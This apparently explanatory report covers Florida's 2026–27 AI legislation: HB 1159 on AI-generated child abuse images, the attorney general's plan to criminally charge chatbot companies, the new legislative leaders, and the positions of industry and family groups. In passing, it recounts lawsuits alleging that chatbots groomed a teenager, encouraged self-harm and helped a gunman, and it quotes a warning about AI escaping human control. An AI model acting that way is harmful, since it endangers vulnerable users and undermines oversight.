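The Senate was ready to take up HB 1159 because Senator Jonathan Martin, a Republican from Fort Myers, had been moving the matching bill, SB 1750, through committees at the same time. The Criminal Justice Committee, which Martin chaired, backed his bill 8 to 0, according to the Florida Senate's *Committee Meeting Expanded Agenda* (2026). The Fiscal Policy Committee backed it 18 to 0, according to the Florida Senate. On 9 March, senators withdrew HB 1159 from the Rules Committee, substituted it for Martin's bill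 and passed it 37 to 0. The AI Bill of Rights was still waiting in the House that day.

DeSantis signed HB 1159 in Tampa on 31 March. (The Alligator gives 3 March, the date of the House vote.) Uthmeier, Glass and Jacques joined him, according to The Florida Channel's *3/31/26 Signing of HB* (2026).

The governor's statement in Space Coast Daily's *Gov. Ron DeSantis Signs Legislation Strengthening Protections for Children* (2026) was about "dangerous criminals and sex offenders" and did not mention technology companies. That was a fair description of the 87-page bill. Much of it is a chart ranking felonies by severity, and the section on AI-generated images takes up about 50 lines and does not use the words "artificial intelligence". Other sections created a life felony for using a child under 12 in a sexual performance and raised the penalties for sexual contact with animals.

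DeSantis signed a second bill that day, HB 445, which requires judges to jail people convicted of certain dangerous crimes while they await sentencing. Uthmeier said his office had proposed it the year before, after a man free on bond following a conviction killed his five-year-old stepdaughter. He thanked Martin and Representative Greco for carrying it. So he has already turned one proposal into law by finding sponsors in both chambers. But a bill that changes when convicted people go to jail is much easier to write than one that creates a new crime for companies.

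### Could prosecutors charge a company?

The three AI image offenses in the Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 1159* (2026) apply to any "person" and use "he or she" for that person. They could still cover companies, because Florida's general definitions count a corporation as a person where the context permits. But the text doesn't name AI developers, so to charge a company, a prosecutor would have to use offenses that legislators wrote with individuals in mind.

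Suppose a man in Orlando asks an online image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and gets it. He has intentionally created it and can go to prison. The company almost certainly hasn't committed the same offense, because prosecutors would have to prove that it intended to create CSAM. They might be able to prove that against a business that built and advertised a tool for this purpose. But a company with a general-purpose generator would have a strong defense, even if it knew that a few users got around its filters.

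The new transmission offense is a bigger risk for the company. It requires only that the sender "knew or reasonably should have known" what it was transmitting, which is much closer to negligence than to intent. The statute defines transmitting an image as sending it and causing its delivery by any medium, including the Internet. A generator running on a company's servers arguably does that each time it returns a picture to a user. The offense also covers senders outside Florida when the recipient is in the state, so being based in California wouldn't help.

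The company would reply that nobody there saw the image, so nobody could have known it was being sent. That defense would be weak if the company's own filter had flagged the image and the system delivered it anyway. The case is harder if the company had only general warnings that certain requests produced illegal images. Under the law, the sender must have had reason to know that it "was transmitting" the material. That wording seems to refer to a particular image, but a court could decide that ignoring repeated warnings was enough.

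The older law on transmitting ordinary CSAM exempts "subscription-based transmissions such as list servers". The new offense uses that law's definition of "transmit" but doesn't repeat the exemption, so the company couldn't count on it to protect a paid service.

Possession requires knowledge, so a company would be at risk mainly if its staff found illegal images in users' accounts and kept them there. A developer that only publishes a model for others to download faces even less risk, because the law defines the illegal material as an image, which does not cover a model that could produce one.

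The law could also create legal risk for companies trying to prevent CSAM. An engineer who asks a model for an illegal picture to test its filter, and gets one, has arguably created it intentionally. The section exempts material held for a law enforcement investigation, but only from the possession offense, and has no exception for safety testing. A bill based on the September proposal could make this worse by threatening companies with prosecution for failures they can't legally test for.

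Even if convicted, a company would normally pay no more than $10,000 per count in fines. The law also leaves out most of what Uthmeier wants to punish, because a chatbot that advises a gunman or a burglar produces text, which the law does not cover.

### The cases so far

All the defendants in the Florida cases described here are individuals, and most also faced charges unrelated to AI.

When Uthmeier's office announced its criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, it cited two cases as signs that Florida was already acting against AI crime. One was a 135-year prison sentence for a man who possessed CSAM, "some of which were AI-generated". The man is almost certainly David Robert McKeown of Volusia County. He was sentenced for possessing child pornography and for sexual conduct with an animal, according to the office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Announces 135-Year Prison Sentence for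 Predator*.

AI therefore accounted for some share of the images in that case. The April announcement doesn't specify that share or how many of the 135 years were for the AI-generated images. Sentences this long usually come from adding up counts, because Florida treats each image as a separate offense. At the old five-year maximum for possession, 27 consecutive terms would total 135 years, though McKeown may have faced fewer counts with longer terms. The sentence shows that prosecutors could get very long terms before HB 1159 took effect, but it is poor evidence of how a court would punish someone who had only AI-generated images.

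The other case was still pending in April, and the office didn't name the defendant. He faced 100 criminal charges, 46 of them for AI-generated CSAM, so AI matters much more in this case. The old five-year maximum on each of those 46 counts would in theory add up to 230 years. The charges predate 1 July, so the higher penalties in HB 1159 can't apply to them.

In a 2025 case, a man named Smith pleaded guilty to 15 counts of possessing CSAM and six of possessing AI-generated child pornography. He was sentenced to 10 years in prison and 10 years of sex-offender probation, the Florida Attorney General's Office reported. Uthmeier's statewide prosecutors handled the case, so they have won at least one conviction under the 2024 law. But Smith also had files showing the abuse of real children, some as young as six, which would have sent him to prison anyway.

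The Alligator reported that Alachua County sheriff's deputies arrested a University of Florida clinical assistant professor on 8 July, after HB 1159 took effect, on a charge of possessing CSAM. They later found files with AI-generated content, which led to more charges. If those charges are for possessing images of invented children, the maximum sentence for each is still five years.

Two federal sentences in Florida were longer than Smith's, but AI was a small part of both cases. A judge gave Justin Ryan Culmo 75 years on six counts, only one of which concerned an altered image of a minor, according to *Oldsmar Man Sentenced To 75 Years*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Middle District of Florida. David Andrew Ogden got 170 years. The same office said that his phone held more than 1,000 AI-generated images, but that he had also used it to record his abuse of real children.

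HB 1159 tripled the maximum penalty for creating AI-generated CSAM, but none of these accounts describes a state conviction for that offense. The Office of Economic and Demographic Research found that Florida sent no one to prison or supervision for it in 2024–25, while 316 people went to prison for soliciting or possessing ordinary child pornography. The AI offense was new, and the count may leave out people whose main conviction was for a more serious crime. Still, the state's forecasters expected the higher penalty to have an insignificant effect on the prison population. Jennifer Dritt, who directs the Florida Council Against Sexual Violence, told The Alligator that the law was "certainly not meaningless" but that its impact remained to be seen.

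### Why nobody voted against it

HB 1159 probably passed easily mainly because the crime was familiar, though the official records show only how legislators voted, not why. Florida had punished people for possessing CSAM for decades and had extended the crime to AI images two years earlier. Legislators therefore mostly had to decide whether five years was enough punishment, not whether a machine can take part in a crime.

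HB 1159 was also easier to pass because the expected defendant was an individual whom almost nobody wants to defend. Unlike the AI Bill of Rights, it required no product changes, and large AI companies already forbid users to make CSAM, so they had little reason to spend money fighting the bill.

None of the records or news reports on the bill mentions a group that opposed it, but the Judiciary Committee removed several mandatory minimum sentences before the floor vote, which suggests that someone thought the bill was too harsh. After that, any legislator who wanted to vote against the AI section would also have had to vote against tougher penalties for child abuse, a few months before an election.

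Perez's argument that Washington should handle AI was also weaker here, because states have always punished sex crimes.

Legislators did have one good reason to hesitate, a 2002 U.S. Supreme Court ruling. *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show minors but involved no real children. Florida Senate staff described the ruling in their analysis of Martin's bill. Lower courts have since upheld bans on altered pictures of real, identifiable children, but Florida's AI offense applies specifically to fictitious ones. The state could argue that its law is narrower than the federal ban because the image must look like a real person, and that many such images are obscene and therefore unprotected. But a defendant charged only over images of invented children would still have a serious First Amendment argument.

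The unanimous votes suggest that constitutional doubts alone won't stop Florida legislators from passing a popular criminal law. They are much weaker evidence of whether legislators would support prosecuting AI companies, because HB 1159 didn't propose that. The bill's "reasonably should have known" standard came almost word for word from the existing law on transmitting ordinary CSAM, and nobody had to defend applying it to a software company, so it is a weaker precedent for the September proposal than it might appear.

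A sponsor starting with the easiest part of the proposal could add a section on companies to the CSAM laws, where Glass has already suggested that more legislation may be needed. The section could punish a company that keeps offering an image generator after learning that it produces CSAM, and protect one that tests its filters and fixes them. The House would find this much harder to reject, though it would not address the Florida State shooting.

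## The new Legislature and the 2027 session

Two news searches and a web search on 6 December 2026 found no reports of legislators acting on the September proposal and no AI bill of any kind for the 2027 session. The searches did not cover the Senate and House lists of filed bills, so they could have missed a bill that no reporter had written about.

The biggest change since September is that Sam Garrison replaced Perez as House Speaker on 17 November. Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, near Jacksonville, used his first speech to urge members to act on AI.

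### The search for a sponsor

Uthmeier said in September that he had spoken with several lawmakers, whom *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* (2026) describes only as "interested in the issue". Those lawmakers may still prefer a different law, and none of the reports on his announcement cited here names anyone who has offered to sponsor his bill.

Senators Jonathan Martin and Tom Leek would be natural sponsors. Martin carried the jail bill that Uthmeier's office proposed, and he chaired the Criminal Justice Committee in 2026. Leek has already taken one long AI bill through the Senate. Uthmeier would also want a House sponsor, because the AI Bill of Rights failed there.

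The lack of a bill in early December is only weak evidence that nobody wants to file one. Hunschofsky filed her companion chatbot bill 40 days before the 2026 session opened, Leek filed the AI Bill of Rights 22 days before, and Representative Jacques filed HB 1159 only six days before. Bills filed at the same intervals before the 2027 session would appear on 21 January, 8 February and 24 February. A new crime for companies is also harder to draft than a longer sentence for an existing crime, so Uthmeier's lawyers may need most of that time.

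Lawmakers may have less time to file bills than last year's schedule suggests. On 17 November, House members were considering rule changes that included earlier filing deadlines, according to The Miami Focal's *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Representative Gallop Franklin, a Tallahassee Democrat, objected that "our constituents' needs do not follow our legislative calendar". An earlier deadline would be a bigger problem for a proposal that has not been drafted than for a bill that a sponsor can refile from last year.

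### Garrison's three positions on AI

Garrison was undecided about AI a year ago. In an interview on 29 December 2025, he said DeSantis believed AI was heading in a direction that was bad for Floridians. "I'm not sure that I agree or disagree with him on that," Garrison said, though he thought the governor had "some very, very good points" (Jacksonville Today, *Rep. Garrison predicts AI debate as legislative session begins*, January 2026).

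He was much firmer about data centers, the large computer facilities that AI companies rely on. He said a landowner should be free to host one, but the state would have to regulate it "like heck" so that it didn't harm its neighbors' water or electricity supply. He also ruled out state incentives to attract data centers. The Legislature has since dealt with part of what he wanted by passing a 2026 law on data centers' electricity and water costs.

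In the same interview, Garrison predicted that AI would probably cause more tension than any subject except property taxes, because opinions on it didn't follow party lines. The Senate's votes on the AI Bill of Rights support his point about party lines. Senators from both parties passed it, and all the senators who opposed it were Republicans.

By April, Garrison was standing beside Perez and deferring to the federal government. Perez was still Speaker, and Garrison, his designated successor, would have risked a fight within their party by contradicting him in public. Garrison's April remarks may therefore be weaker evidence of his own views than his December interview or his November speech.

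Garrison's speech on 17 November broke clearly with Perez. According to The Miami Focal, he warned that AI systems might improve themselves so quickly that people could no longer understand or control them, and said many people in the technology industry expected this within a year or two. "This is not science fiction," he told members, and asked, "Are we AI's tool or is it ours?" The Miami Focal's story is unsigned, but Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan of the News Service of Florida also reported that he called for urgency after two years of deference to Washington.

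Garrison did not explain in these remarks why he had changed his mind since April. He may by then have been free to speak for himself. Congress had also gone another seven months without passing the AI liability bills that might have made a state law unnecessary.

### How well his concerns fit the proposal

Garrison and Uthmeier both want the state to act quickly, but they are worried about different problems. Uthmeier wants to punish a company after its chatbot contributes to a crime. Garrison spoke about AI that nobody can control, and a fine after the fact would be a poor remedy for that. A legislator who shared Garrison's concern would more likely require companies to test their most capable models, report dangerous incidents or show that they can shut a system down.

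Garrison's speech is closer to Uthmeier's lawsuit than to his proposal for criminal penalties. In September, Uthmeier asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails, which is an attempt to prevent harm. If Garrison wants Florida to restrain the development of AI, he might prefer a civil law that imposes the same restriction.

A bill could serve both aims by requiring companies with practical control of a system to run safety tests, and making it a crime to skip them or hide the results. This would give Garrison a rule that applies before anyone is hurt and Uthmeier a criminal penalty. But the offense would be different from taking part in a user's crime, and it might not cover a company whose well-tested chatbot answered a gunman's questions.

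We also can't tell from the new Speaker's support for "urgency" whether he would accept criminal penalties. The accounts of his speech do not mention Uthmeier's plan. Garrison could reasonably think that Florida must act on AI soon and that prosecuting software companies is the wrong way to do it.

### The new House committees

Garrison also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee, which will examine AI and other new technologies and oversee the state's technology services. Sexton (2026) reported in *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption* that Garrison had told members about two new standing committees in a memo on 5 November, and this is probably one of them.

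In Perez's House, the AI Bill of Rights never got past the Information Technology Budget and Policy Subcommittee. A full committee with AI in its remit is a more obvious place to send AI bills, but it doesn't guarantee them a hearing, because it could spend two years holding workshops on AI instead.

The committee's chair will have a lot of influence over that choice. Garrison announced the House's committee chairs on 9 November, and they are to serve for his two-year term (Sexton, 2026, *Speaker Designate Sam Garrison names committee chairs*). The Miami Focal's account of the new committee does not name its chair. If the chair dislikes the September proposal, Uthmeier could face the same person again in 2028, unless Garrison sends the bill to another committee.

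A bill creating a crime would probably also have to pass a committee that handles criminal law, as HB 1159 did. Members there would ask about intent and sentencing, while the technology committee would be more likely to ask what companies can control. Each extra committee is another place for the bill to stall. House leaders assigned HB 1395 to four committees, so assigning Uthmeier's bill to only two would be an early sign that they want it to pass.

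Another of Garrison's committees, the House Public Integrity Committee, could be awkward for Uthmeier. It will investigate public corruption, and a grand jury had placed Uthmeier at the center of the Hope Florida scandal. None of these reports connects the committee to him. If it did investigate Hope Florida, the House might be considering his bill while investigating him, and some representatives would then be reluctant to give his office more power.

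Garrison's ties to DeSantis, however, could help Uthmeier's bill. Jacksonville Today described Garrison as an ally of DeSantis, and Uthmeier used to be DeSantis's chief of staff. Perez's feud with DeSantis had made it easier for the House to refuse the governor's AI bill, and Garrison should at least be more receptive to Uthmeier's.

### Boyd and the Senate

The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, put the cost of living first. "It is imperative that we tackle affordability," he said on 17 November, although The Miami Focal reported that he gave few specifics. The story does not quote him on AI.

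*Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI among the priorities that the House and Senate leaders laid out for the next two years, along with education and the environment. That suggests Boyd is at least willing to take up the subject. However, a shared list is weak evidence of how strongly either leader feels about each item, and Garrison made most of the reported comments about AI.

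Boyd was a senator when the Senate passed the AI Bill of Rights in March and April, and he did not vote against it. The Senate has twice approved civil penalties for AI companies, so it needs less persuading than the House to regulate them. Uthmeier would mainly have to explain to senators why civil penalties aren't enough.

### A smaller Republican majority

Democrats gained seats in November and now hold 50 of the 120 in the House, their largest caucus in decades. That leaves Republicans with at most 70. A bill needs 61 votes if everyone is present, so Republicans could pass the September proposal without Democratic votes if no more than nine of their own members opposed it.

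Democrats may help pass the proposal. Their leader, Hunschofsky, sponsored the companion chatbot bill that died in the House in March. She said after the election that her caucus was "ready to listen", and she has already shown an interest in making chatbot companies answer to the attorney general. But her bill relied on civil suits, so she might object to going straight to prosecution. Some Democrats might also be reluctant to give Uthmeier a new criminal law to enforce, as he narrowly beat their party's candidate.

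Democrats' votes would matter more if the bill ran late. The chamber can waive the rule requiring readings on three separate days only by a two-thirds vote, which is 80 votes if every member is present. Republicans would need at least ten Democrats to reach that total, and the same number to override a veto.

Franklin also objected to a proposed rule that would let the House rewrite a bill and pass it on the same day. The rule could help Uthmeier if his text were not ready until April, since a sponsor could add it to another bill near the end of the session. That would be a risky way to write a criminal law, because members might have only a few hours to notice a change from "knows" to "should have known," which could decide whether a company is guilty.

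### Bills that could carry the proposal

No competing AI bill for 2027 appeared in the searches, so legislators do not yet have a specific bill to which they could attach the September proposal. Every AI bill that failed in 2026 would have to be filed again. If their sponsors did that, the proposal could plausibly be added to several of them.

The AI Bill of Rights would be the closest fit for criminal penalties, because a criminal section could follow its civil ones. But Leek or another sponsor might refuse the addition. The bill has a good record in the Senate, and adding criminal penalties would give its opponents a new reason to vote against it.

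A bill limited to companion chatbots would be easier to pass but less useful to Uthmeier. Any amendment would probably have to stay within the bill's subject, and ChatGPT may not count as a companion chatbot. The new crime might then not cover the Florida State shooting, his main example.

A bill on sex crimes or fraud might include a smaller part of the plan, such as a penalty for companies that keep offering tools they know criminals are using. The rules on medical advice could go into a health care bill. Splitting the proposal this way would give each part a better chance of passing, but Uthmeier would lose the general rule he announced in September.

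Legislators have to carry out Amendment 3, the property tax cut that more than 60 percent of voters approved in November, so the bill that does this is the most certain to get a vote in 2027. They cannot add Uthmeier's criminal penalties for AI companies to that bill, because Florida's constitution limits each law to one subject.

### Property taxes and the special session that didn't happen

Amendment 3 could still affect the proposal by taking up legislators' time. It raises the homestead exemption, the part of a home's value not subject to property tax, from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. Local governments would lose an estimated $12 billion. Garrison called it "the biggest fiscal challenge Florida has faced in a generation".

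He has organized the new term accordingly. On 1 December he held a training day for new members, which he called "Legislator University", with sessions on the state budget, executive agencies and Amendment 3, according to *'The ball's in their court'* (Payne, 2026).

A crime bill can pass in a crowded session. HB 1159 passed both chambers in the 2026 regular session, even though they couldn't agree on a budget. But that bill was uncontroversial. A disputed bill needs time for hearings and negotiation, and the leaders of both chambers may have little to spare.

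For a few weeks in November, it seemed legislators might meet sooner. Soule wrote on 18 November of an "upcoming special session" on Amendment 3. Rohrer and Urban (2026) reported in *Legislative leaders resist DeSantis’ push for special session on property tax cuts* that on the morning of 2 December, DeSantis was still pressing for a session before the end of the year, while the new leaders preferred to wait. Later that day, DeSantis told reporters he would not call one and trusted legislators to work out the details, Payne reported.

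Reports through 2 December do not show that anyone had called a special session on any subject. A session on property taxes would not have helped Uthmeier unless DeSantis had added AI to the agenda, as he did in April. DeSantis leaves office on 5 January, according to The Miami Focal's *DeSantis Won't Call Special Session on Amendment 3* (2026). Donalds will then have the power to call a special session.

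The proposal's next realistic chance to advance is in January and February, when Florida's committees usually meet to prepare for a March session. A sponsor who filed a bill by then could ask for an early hearing and learn members' objections in time to change the text. If the bill were filed close to 2 March, the sponsor would have about sixty days to get it through the committees and both chambers.

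## Where the governor, the AI industry and advocacy groups stand

Almost nobody outside Uthmeier's press conference has commented publicly on the September proposal. As of 5 December 2026, a search found no statement about it from DeSantis, Governor-elect Byron Donalds, OpenAI, any other AI company, a technology trade group or an advocacy group. This may be because Uthmeier has not published any text to endorse or oppose.

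Many of these parties have taken positions on other AI laws, mainly the AI Bill of Rights. Legislators will probably hear the same arguments again in 2027, but those positions may not carry over to criminal penalties. A parent who wants to control a child's chatbot account may have no opinion on prosecuting OpenAI, and a company that opposed the 33-page civil bill might object less, or much more, to a short criminal one.

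The clearest supporter besides Uthmeier is Mark Glass, the head of the state police. Green described the two men as proposing the new laws together. But Glass's remarks in *Florida AG Seeks Criminal Penalties For Chatbot Companies Abetting Crimes* are about AI-generated sexual images of children, and he did not say there that companies should face charges when a chatbot advises a gunman. Glass answers to the governor and Cabinet, but his presence in Tampa is not a statement from DeSantis.

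### DeSantis and the White House

DeSantis has argued since at least the summer of 2025 that states should be free to regulate AI. That summer, he opposed a proposal in Congress to bar states from regulating it for ten years, according to WUSF (2025). Congress didn't pass the proposal, but he was still warning about a ten-year ban when he announced the AI Bill of Rights in December.

A week after that announcement, Trump signed his executive order on state AI laws. States whose laws conflict with White House policy could face lawsuits and lose federal money for high-speed internet, according to WUSF's *Artificial intelligence Bill of Rights emerges in Florida Senate*.

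DeSantis answered on 15 December at a public discussion in Jupiter, where he appeared with three parents who said chatbots had harmed their children. He said the order "doesn't apply against the states directly", Orlando Weekly reported. He also expected Florida to win if the Justice Department sued under the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts use to strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily. But his answer didn't address the internet funding, which could worry legislators even if every Florida law survived in court.

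DeSantis kept pressing for AI regulation through the 2026 session. He called for it in his last state-of-the-state address, according to Bloomberg Government's *DeSantis Amplifies Warning on ‘Real Perils’ of AI, Data Centers* (2026), and Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported that he had spent months touring the state and warning of an "age of darkness and deceit". Late in the session, he invited parents and researchers to the Capitol to talk about chatbots that manipulate children. "I think there needs to be a way to pull the plug," he said there, according to Tampa Bay 28's *With time running out, DeSantis revives push for AI protections*. He was promoting the AI Bill of Rights, which did not include suspending a company's business, the penalty his remark sounds a little like and which Uthmeier proposed about six months later.

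DeSantis's argument for state authority would apply to a criminal law at least as well as to the civil one he wanted, since states routinely punish crime. That doesn't mean he supports this particular law. His view matters less than it would have a year ago, because he leaves office on 5 January, eight weeks before the regular session opens.

### Byron Donalds

Donalds, a Republican congressman from Southwest Florida, will decide whether to sign or veto any bill that passes in the 2027 session. The Associated Press called the election for him on the evening of 3 November, when he led the Democrat David Jolly by 50.1 percent to 48.7 percent (Cameron and Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds beats David Jolly, becoming Florida's first Black governor*). Trump, who had won Florida by 13.1 points in 2024, campaigned for him.

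AI is one of the few subjects on which Donalds has publicly disagreed with Trump. "I think that the states do need to lead," he said in Miami on 1 June, the day Uthmeier sued OpenAI. He called this a "slight disagreement" and explained that Congress had trouble passing good policy, according to the Miami Herald's *Trump-endorsed Byron Donalds splits with the president on AI policy* (2026). He shared Trump's worry that California would set the rules for everyone, but he would rather have Florida set them, perhaps with Tennessee and Texas, according to the Washington Examiner's *Byron Donalds voices rare disagreement with Trump on AI policy* (2026).

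The rules he suggested that day would protect minors, give parents more say and let people control the use of their name, image and likeness. These closely match parts of the AI Bill of Rights, but none covers chatbots that help adults commit crimes. He promised only to "look at" the AI Bill of Rights again in 2027.

Byron Donalds endorsed a light federal standard for AI in private conversations and questionnaires, according to Insurance Journal's *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump’s Governor Pick* (2026), although he also supported DeSantis's approach privately and publicly. His wife, the conservative activist Erika Donalds, said on Fox Business in August that Washington should "get out of the way" so AI companies could expand.

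A governor could want one national rule for most AI products and still want Florida to protect children, because Trump's order would leave state child safety laws alone. A general criminal law for chatbot companies would not fit clearly into either category, and it is unclear from Donalds's remarks so far whether he would support one.

He has been most specific about data centers. In July he announced a plan to protect local water and electricity supplies from them (Brown, 2026, *Trump-backed hopeful to succeed DeSantis unveils plan to protect local water, electricity*). Republican rivals had accused him of being too friendly to the industry. The other three leading candidates in the primary promised a hard line on AI, according to *Florida is now OpenAI's biggest problem in red America* (Atterbury and Leonard, 2026). He therefore had good reason to sound tougher that summer than he might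 as governor.

### Election spending

Two groups that disagree about AI regulation had each spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Donalds by mid-August, according to AdImpact figures cited by Insurance Journal. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), favors light regulation. Its backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First Action, whose backers include Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, favors stricter safety rules, including state laws to protect children.

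Leading the Future promised $5 million for Donalds in February. On 4 March it gave $3 million to a new committee, American Mission Florida, according to Jacksonville Today's *As AI grows, so does its influence on Florida politics* (2026). Bill Furst, the Sarasota County property appraiser, chairs the committee, and its listed address is a Staples store in Tallahassee. WGCU (2026) reported that the $3 million was the committee's only funding as of April and that the committee spent $2 million on advertisements for Donalds.

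The Miami Herald wrote in June that Donalds had "received" at least $5 million from Leading the Future, but that is probably the amount the group promised, not the amount it had paid. In July, Jacksonville Today could trace only $3 million, and Leading the Future did not reply to a reporter's question about the rest. The money also went to a separate committee that supported Donalds, not to his campaign.

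Public First Action began spending in mid-July. Its advertisement praised Donalds for "standing with Florida and against Washington" to protect children from AI. Leading the Future's advertisements were about Trump's endorsement and didn't mention AI, perhaps because an AI industry group's support would have appealed to few Republican voters.

Each group says Donalds is on its side, though their accounts of his position at least partly conflict. Leading the Future's spokesman said Donalds understands that Florida's future depends on "embracing American innovation". Chris Stewart, a former congressman who runs Public First's Republican super PAC, said Donalds had been "unequivocal" that states should have a role. Bela Sullivan of the ethics group Issue One said both groups are spending because they "agree money gets you in the room". The Donalds campaign replied that he "answers to no one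 but the people of Florida".

All of this spending came before Uthmeier announced the September proposal, so it can't have been a response. But the president of a company under criminal investigation in Florida has helped fund a group that supported the state's next governor. It is impossible to tell from advertising records whether that will affect a bill, and Donalds was well ahead in the primary polls before most of the money arrived.

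### OpenAI and other AI companies

A search found no comment from OpenAI on whether Florida should create a new crime, though the company has defended itself in the Florida lawsuits. In his September story on the proposal, Mitch Perry of States Newsroom quoted OpenAI's April statement on safety, which could be mistaken for a response to the proposal.

In Politico's *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described the company's general approach to state laws, which he calls "reverse federalism." Because Congress is deadlocked, OpenAI encourages large states to pass similar AI safety laws that it can accept, which together would create a national standard in practice. Lehane counted California and New York as successes, and Illinois was next.

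OpenAI does not object to every state AI law. But the California and New York laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the penalties are civil. A company could comply with those laws and still be convicted under the September proposal if the bill's test for criminal liability were loose enough and the company's chatbot helped one user with a robbery. A Florida law that no other state copied would also conflict with Lehane's aim of matching rules across states.

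Anthropic's support for Public First Action shows that it will pay to elect candidates who favor more regulation than Leading the Future does. But Public First's stated interest in Florida was child protection, which is weak evidence of support for criminal penalties.

In November 2025, without waiting for a Florida law, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company said it was "deeply sorry" to remove a key feature but thought it was the right thing to do, according to Central Florida Public Media's *DeSantis says his AI bill of rights will move forward* (2025). Megan Garcia and other parents had already sued the company, so the change supports the argument for liability at least as well as the argument that companies can correct themselves without new laws.

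### What the trade groups argue

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has made the most detailed industry objections to a Florida AI bill. CCIA (2026) wrote to senators on 9 January to oppose SB 482, the first version of the AI Bill of Rights. A search found no comment on the September proposal from CCIA or two similar groups, NetChoice and TechNet.

CCIA said the bill's definitions were so broad that they would cover customer service chats, workplace software and automated safety tools. It argued that unclear rules and large penalties would lead companies to remove features or leave the state. Senator Carlos Guillermo Smith, an Orlando Democrat who supported the bill, also wanted clearer definitions, and the bill's sponsor, Tom Leek, expected to tighten them, according to CBS News' *Florida Senate backs "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights"*. The final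 text exempted customer service bots from the strictest rules.

In its letter, CCIA also criticized what it called "excessive liability". It said that "knowing or reckless", the standard for violations involving minors, was undefined and "highly subjective", and that startups could least afford the resulting lawsuits. The complaint is fair because the bill leaves a key term to the courts, but judges and juries already apply recklessness to drivers, doctors and factory owners. CCIA also wanted companies to have a chance to correct honest mistakes before being punished. Senators partly met that request in February by adding the 45-day period.

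For AI-generated likenesses, CCIA asked for a stricter standard that would make a technology company liable only if it had "actual knowledge". It said the law should pursue people who intentionally do harm "rather than the tools". This is the part of the letter closest to the dispute over the September proposal, though CCIA was writing eight months earlier about a different problem. Uthmeier would presumably respond with his claim that AI is not a silent tool. An actual-knowledge standard might also protect a company from liability when it had ignored its own test results, if nobody there had seen the particular conversation.

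CCIA's remaining objection was to a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws. Leek had already given the usual reply at a committee hearing in January: "If we don't act, and Congress doesn't act, those protections won't exist." A patchwork is a real problem for rules about product design, since a company might have to build a separate age check for each state. It is a smaller problem for criminal law, because robbery and murder are illegal everywhere. But states could still differ on what a company had to know before its chatbot's answer made it guilty, and a cautious developer would have to design for the strictest state's standard.

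In a statement on 27 April, the day before the special session opened, CCIA again called the bill's definitions vague, asked for "clear, targeted solutions" and criticized the bill for lacking standards tied to specific harms. A law based on the September proposal would apply only when someone had committed a crime, so it would at least be tied to a specific harm. Its clarity would depend on how the drafter defined "participates".

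The trade groups CCIA and NetChoice are also challenging in court Florida's 2024 law on children's social media accounts and a 2021 law that restricts platforms from banning political candidates. The case over the 2021 law was still going in January 2026, almost five years after the law passed, so a law on chatbot companies could also spend years in court.

### Families of people harmed

Garcia, an Orlando mother, told U.S. senators in 2025 that chatbots had manipulated and sexually groomed her son Sewell in the last months of his life. She said the chatbot did not suggest that he talk to a person when he mentioned suicidal thoughts, according to Local 10's *AI bill on child safety stalls in Florida House* (2026).

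At the Jupiter discussion in December 2025, Garcia and another mother, named Furniss, said they hoped every state would adopt an AI bill of rights. Furniss is also suing over Character.AI. She said its chatbot had encouraged her son to harm himself and hinted that he should kill his parents, and that he had just come out of a psychiatric facility. She wanted federal protection too. That position is reasonable, since a state law now does not prevent a national one later, but the argument between DeSantis and the White House tends to hide it.

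The testimony influenced the Senate. In a March press release from the Florida Senate (2026), Leek referred to "devastating testimony from parents" and argued that requiring parental consent and regular reminders for companion chatbots would help. A search found no statement from Garcia or Furniss on criminal penalties. Their lawsuits show that they want companies to answer for what chatbots say to children, but they may not want criminal cases, in which the state rather than the families would decide whether to bring charges and whether to accept a plea.

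Relatives of the people killed in the Florida State shooting have a more direct interest, since Uthmeier cites it as his main example. Vandana Joshi is already suing OpenAI over her husband's death. A search found no comment from her on the September proposal, which could not apply to that shooting. The penalties Uthmeier wants include payments to victims, which might help later families who could not afford years of litigation.

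### Advocacy groups

Groups that rarely agree supported the AI Bill of Rights. The Florida AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, and the Christian Family Coalition both backed it at the January hearing, according to CBS News. Rich Templin of the AFL-CIO compared AI to *Jurassic Park*, telling senators that "just because you can do something doesn't necessarily mean you should", as Creative Loafing Tampa Bay reported. His comparison supports almost any kind of caution, so it is little help in deciding whether Florida should use consent rules, job protections or prosecutions.

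Ryan Kennedy of the Florida Citizens Alliance, a conservative group, told the same committee that one-third of children were choosing AI companions for "serious interactions" and that some of these relationships had ended in deaths. CBS News gave no source for the one-third figure. How alarming it is depends on what counts as a serious interaction, since a teenager who asks a chatbot about suicide is in much more danger than one who asks about a breakup.

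The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a free-market group, opposed the bill. In *Profile in Courage* (2026), published three days after then-Speaker Perez refused to take up the bill in the special session, the group praised him for protecting innovation and called the bill "troublingly broad and vague". It also said his decision would complement Trump's proposed national framework. Congress has not passed that framework, which makes it a weaker reason to wait.

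An opinion article in the Miami Herald argued the opposite, that Perez's refusal "plays right into the hands of Big Tech". It said the bill would only have established protections most families assume they already have. That is a good argument for basic rules, such as requiring companies to tell users that a chatbot isn't human. It would be harder to apply to the September proposal, because few people assume a software company can be convicted over a customer's crime.

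Civil liberties groups have commented mostly on lawsuits. EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology took part in Garcia's case, and EPIC welcomed Florida's suit against OpenAI, but none of the three appears to have commented on Uthmeier's plan. Either side could cite EPIC's remark that "no law has an AI exemption," since opponents might use it to ask why Florida needs a separate crime for AI companies.

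### Public opinion

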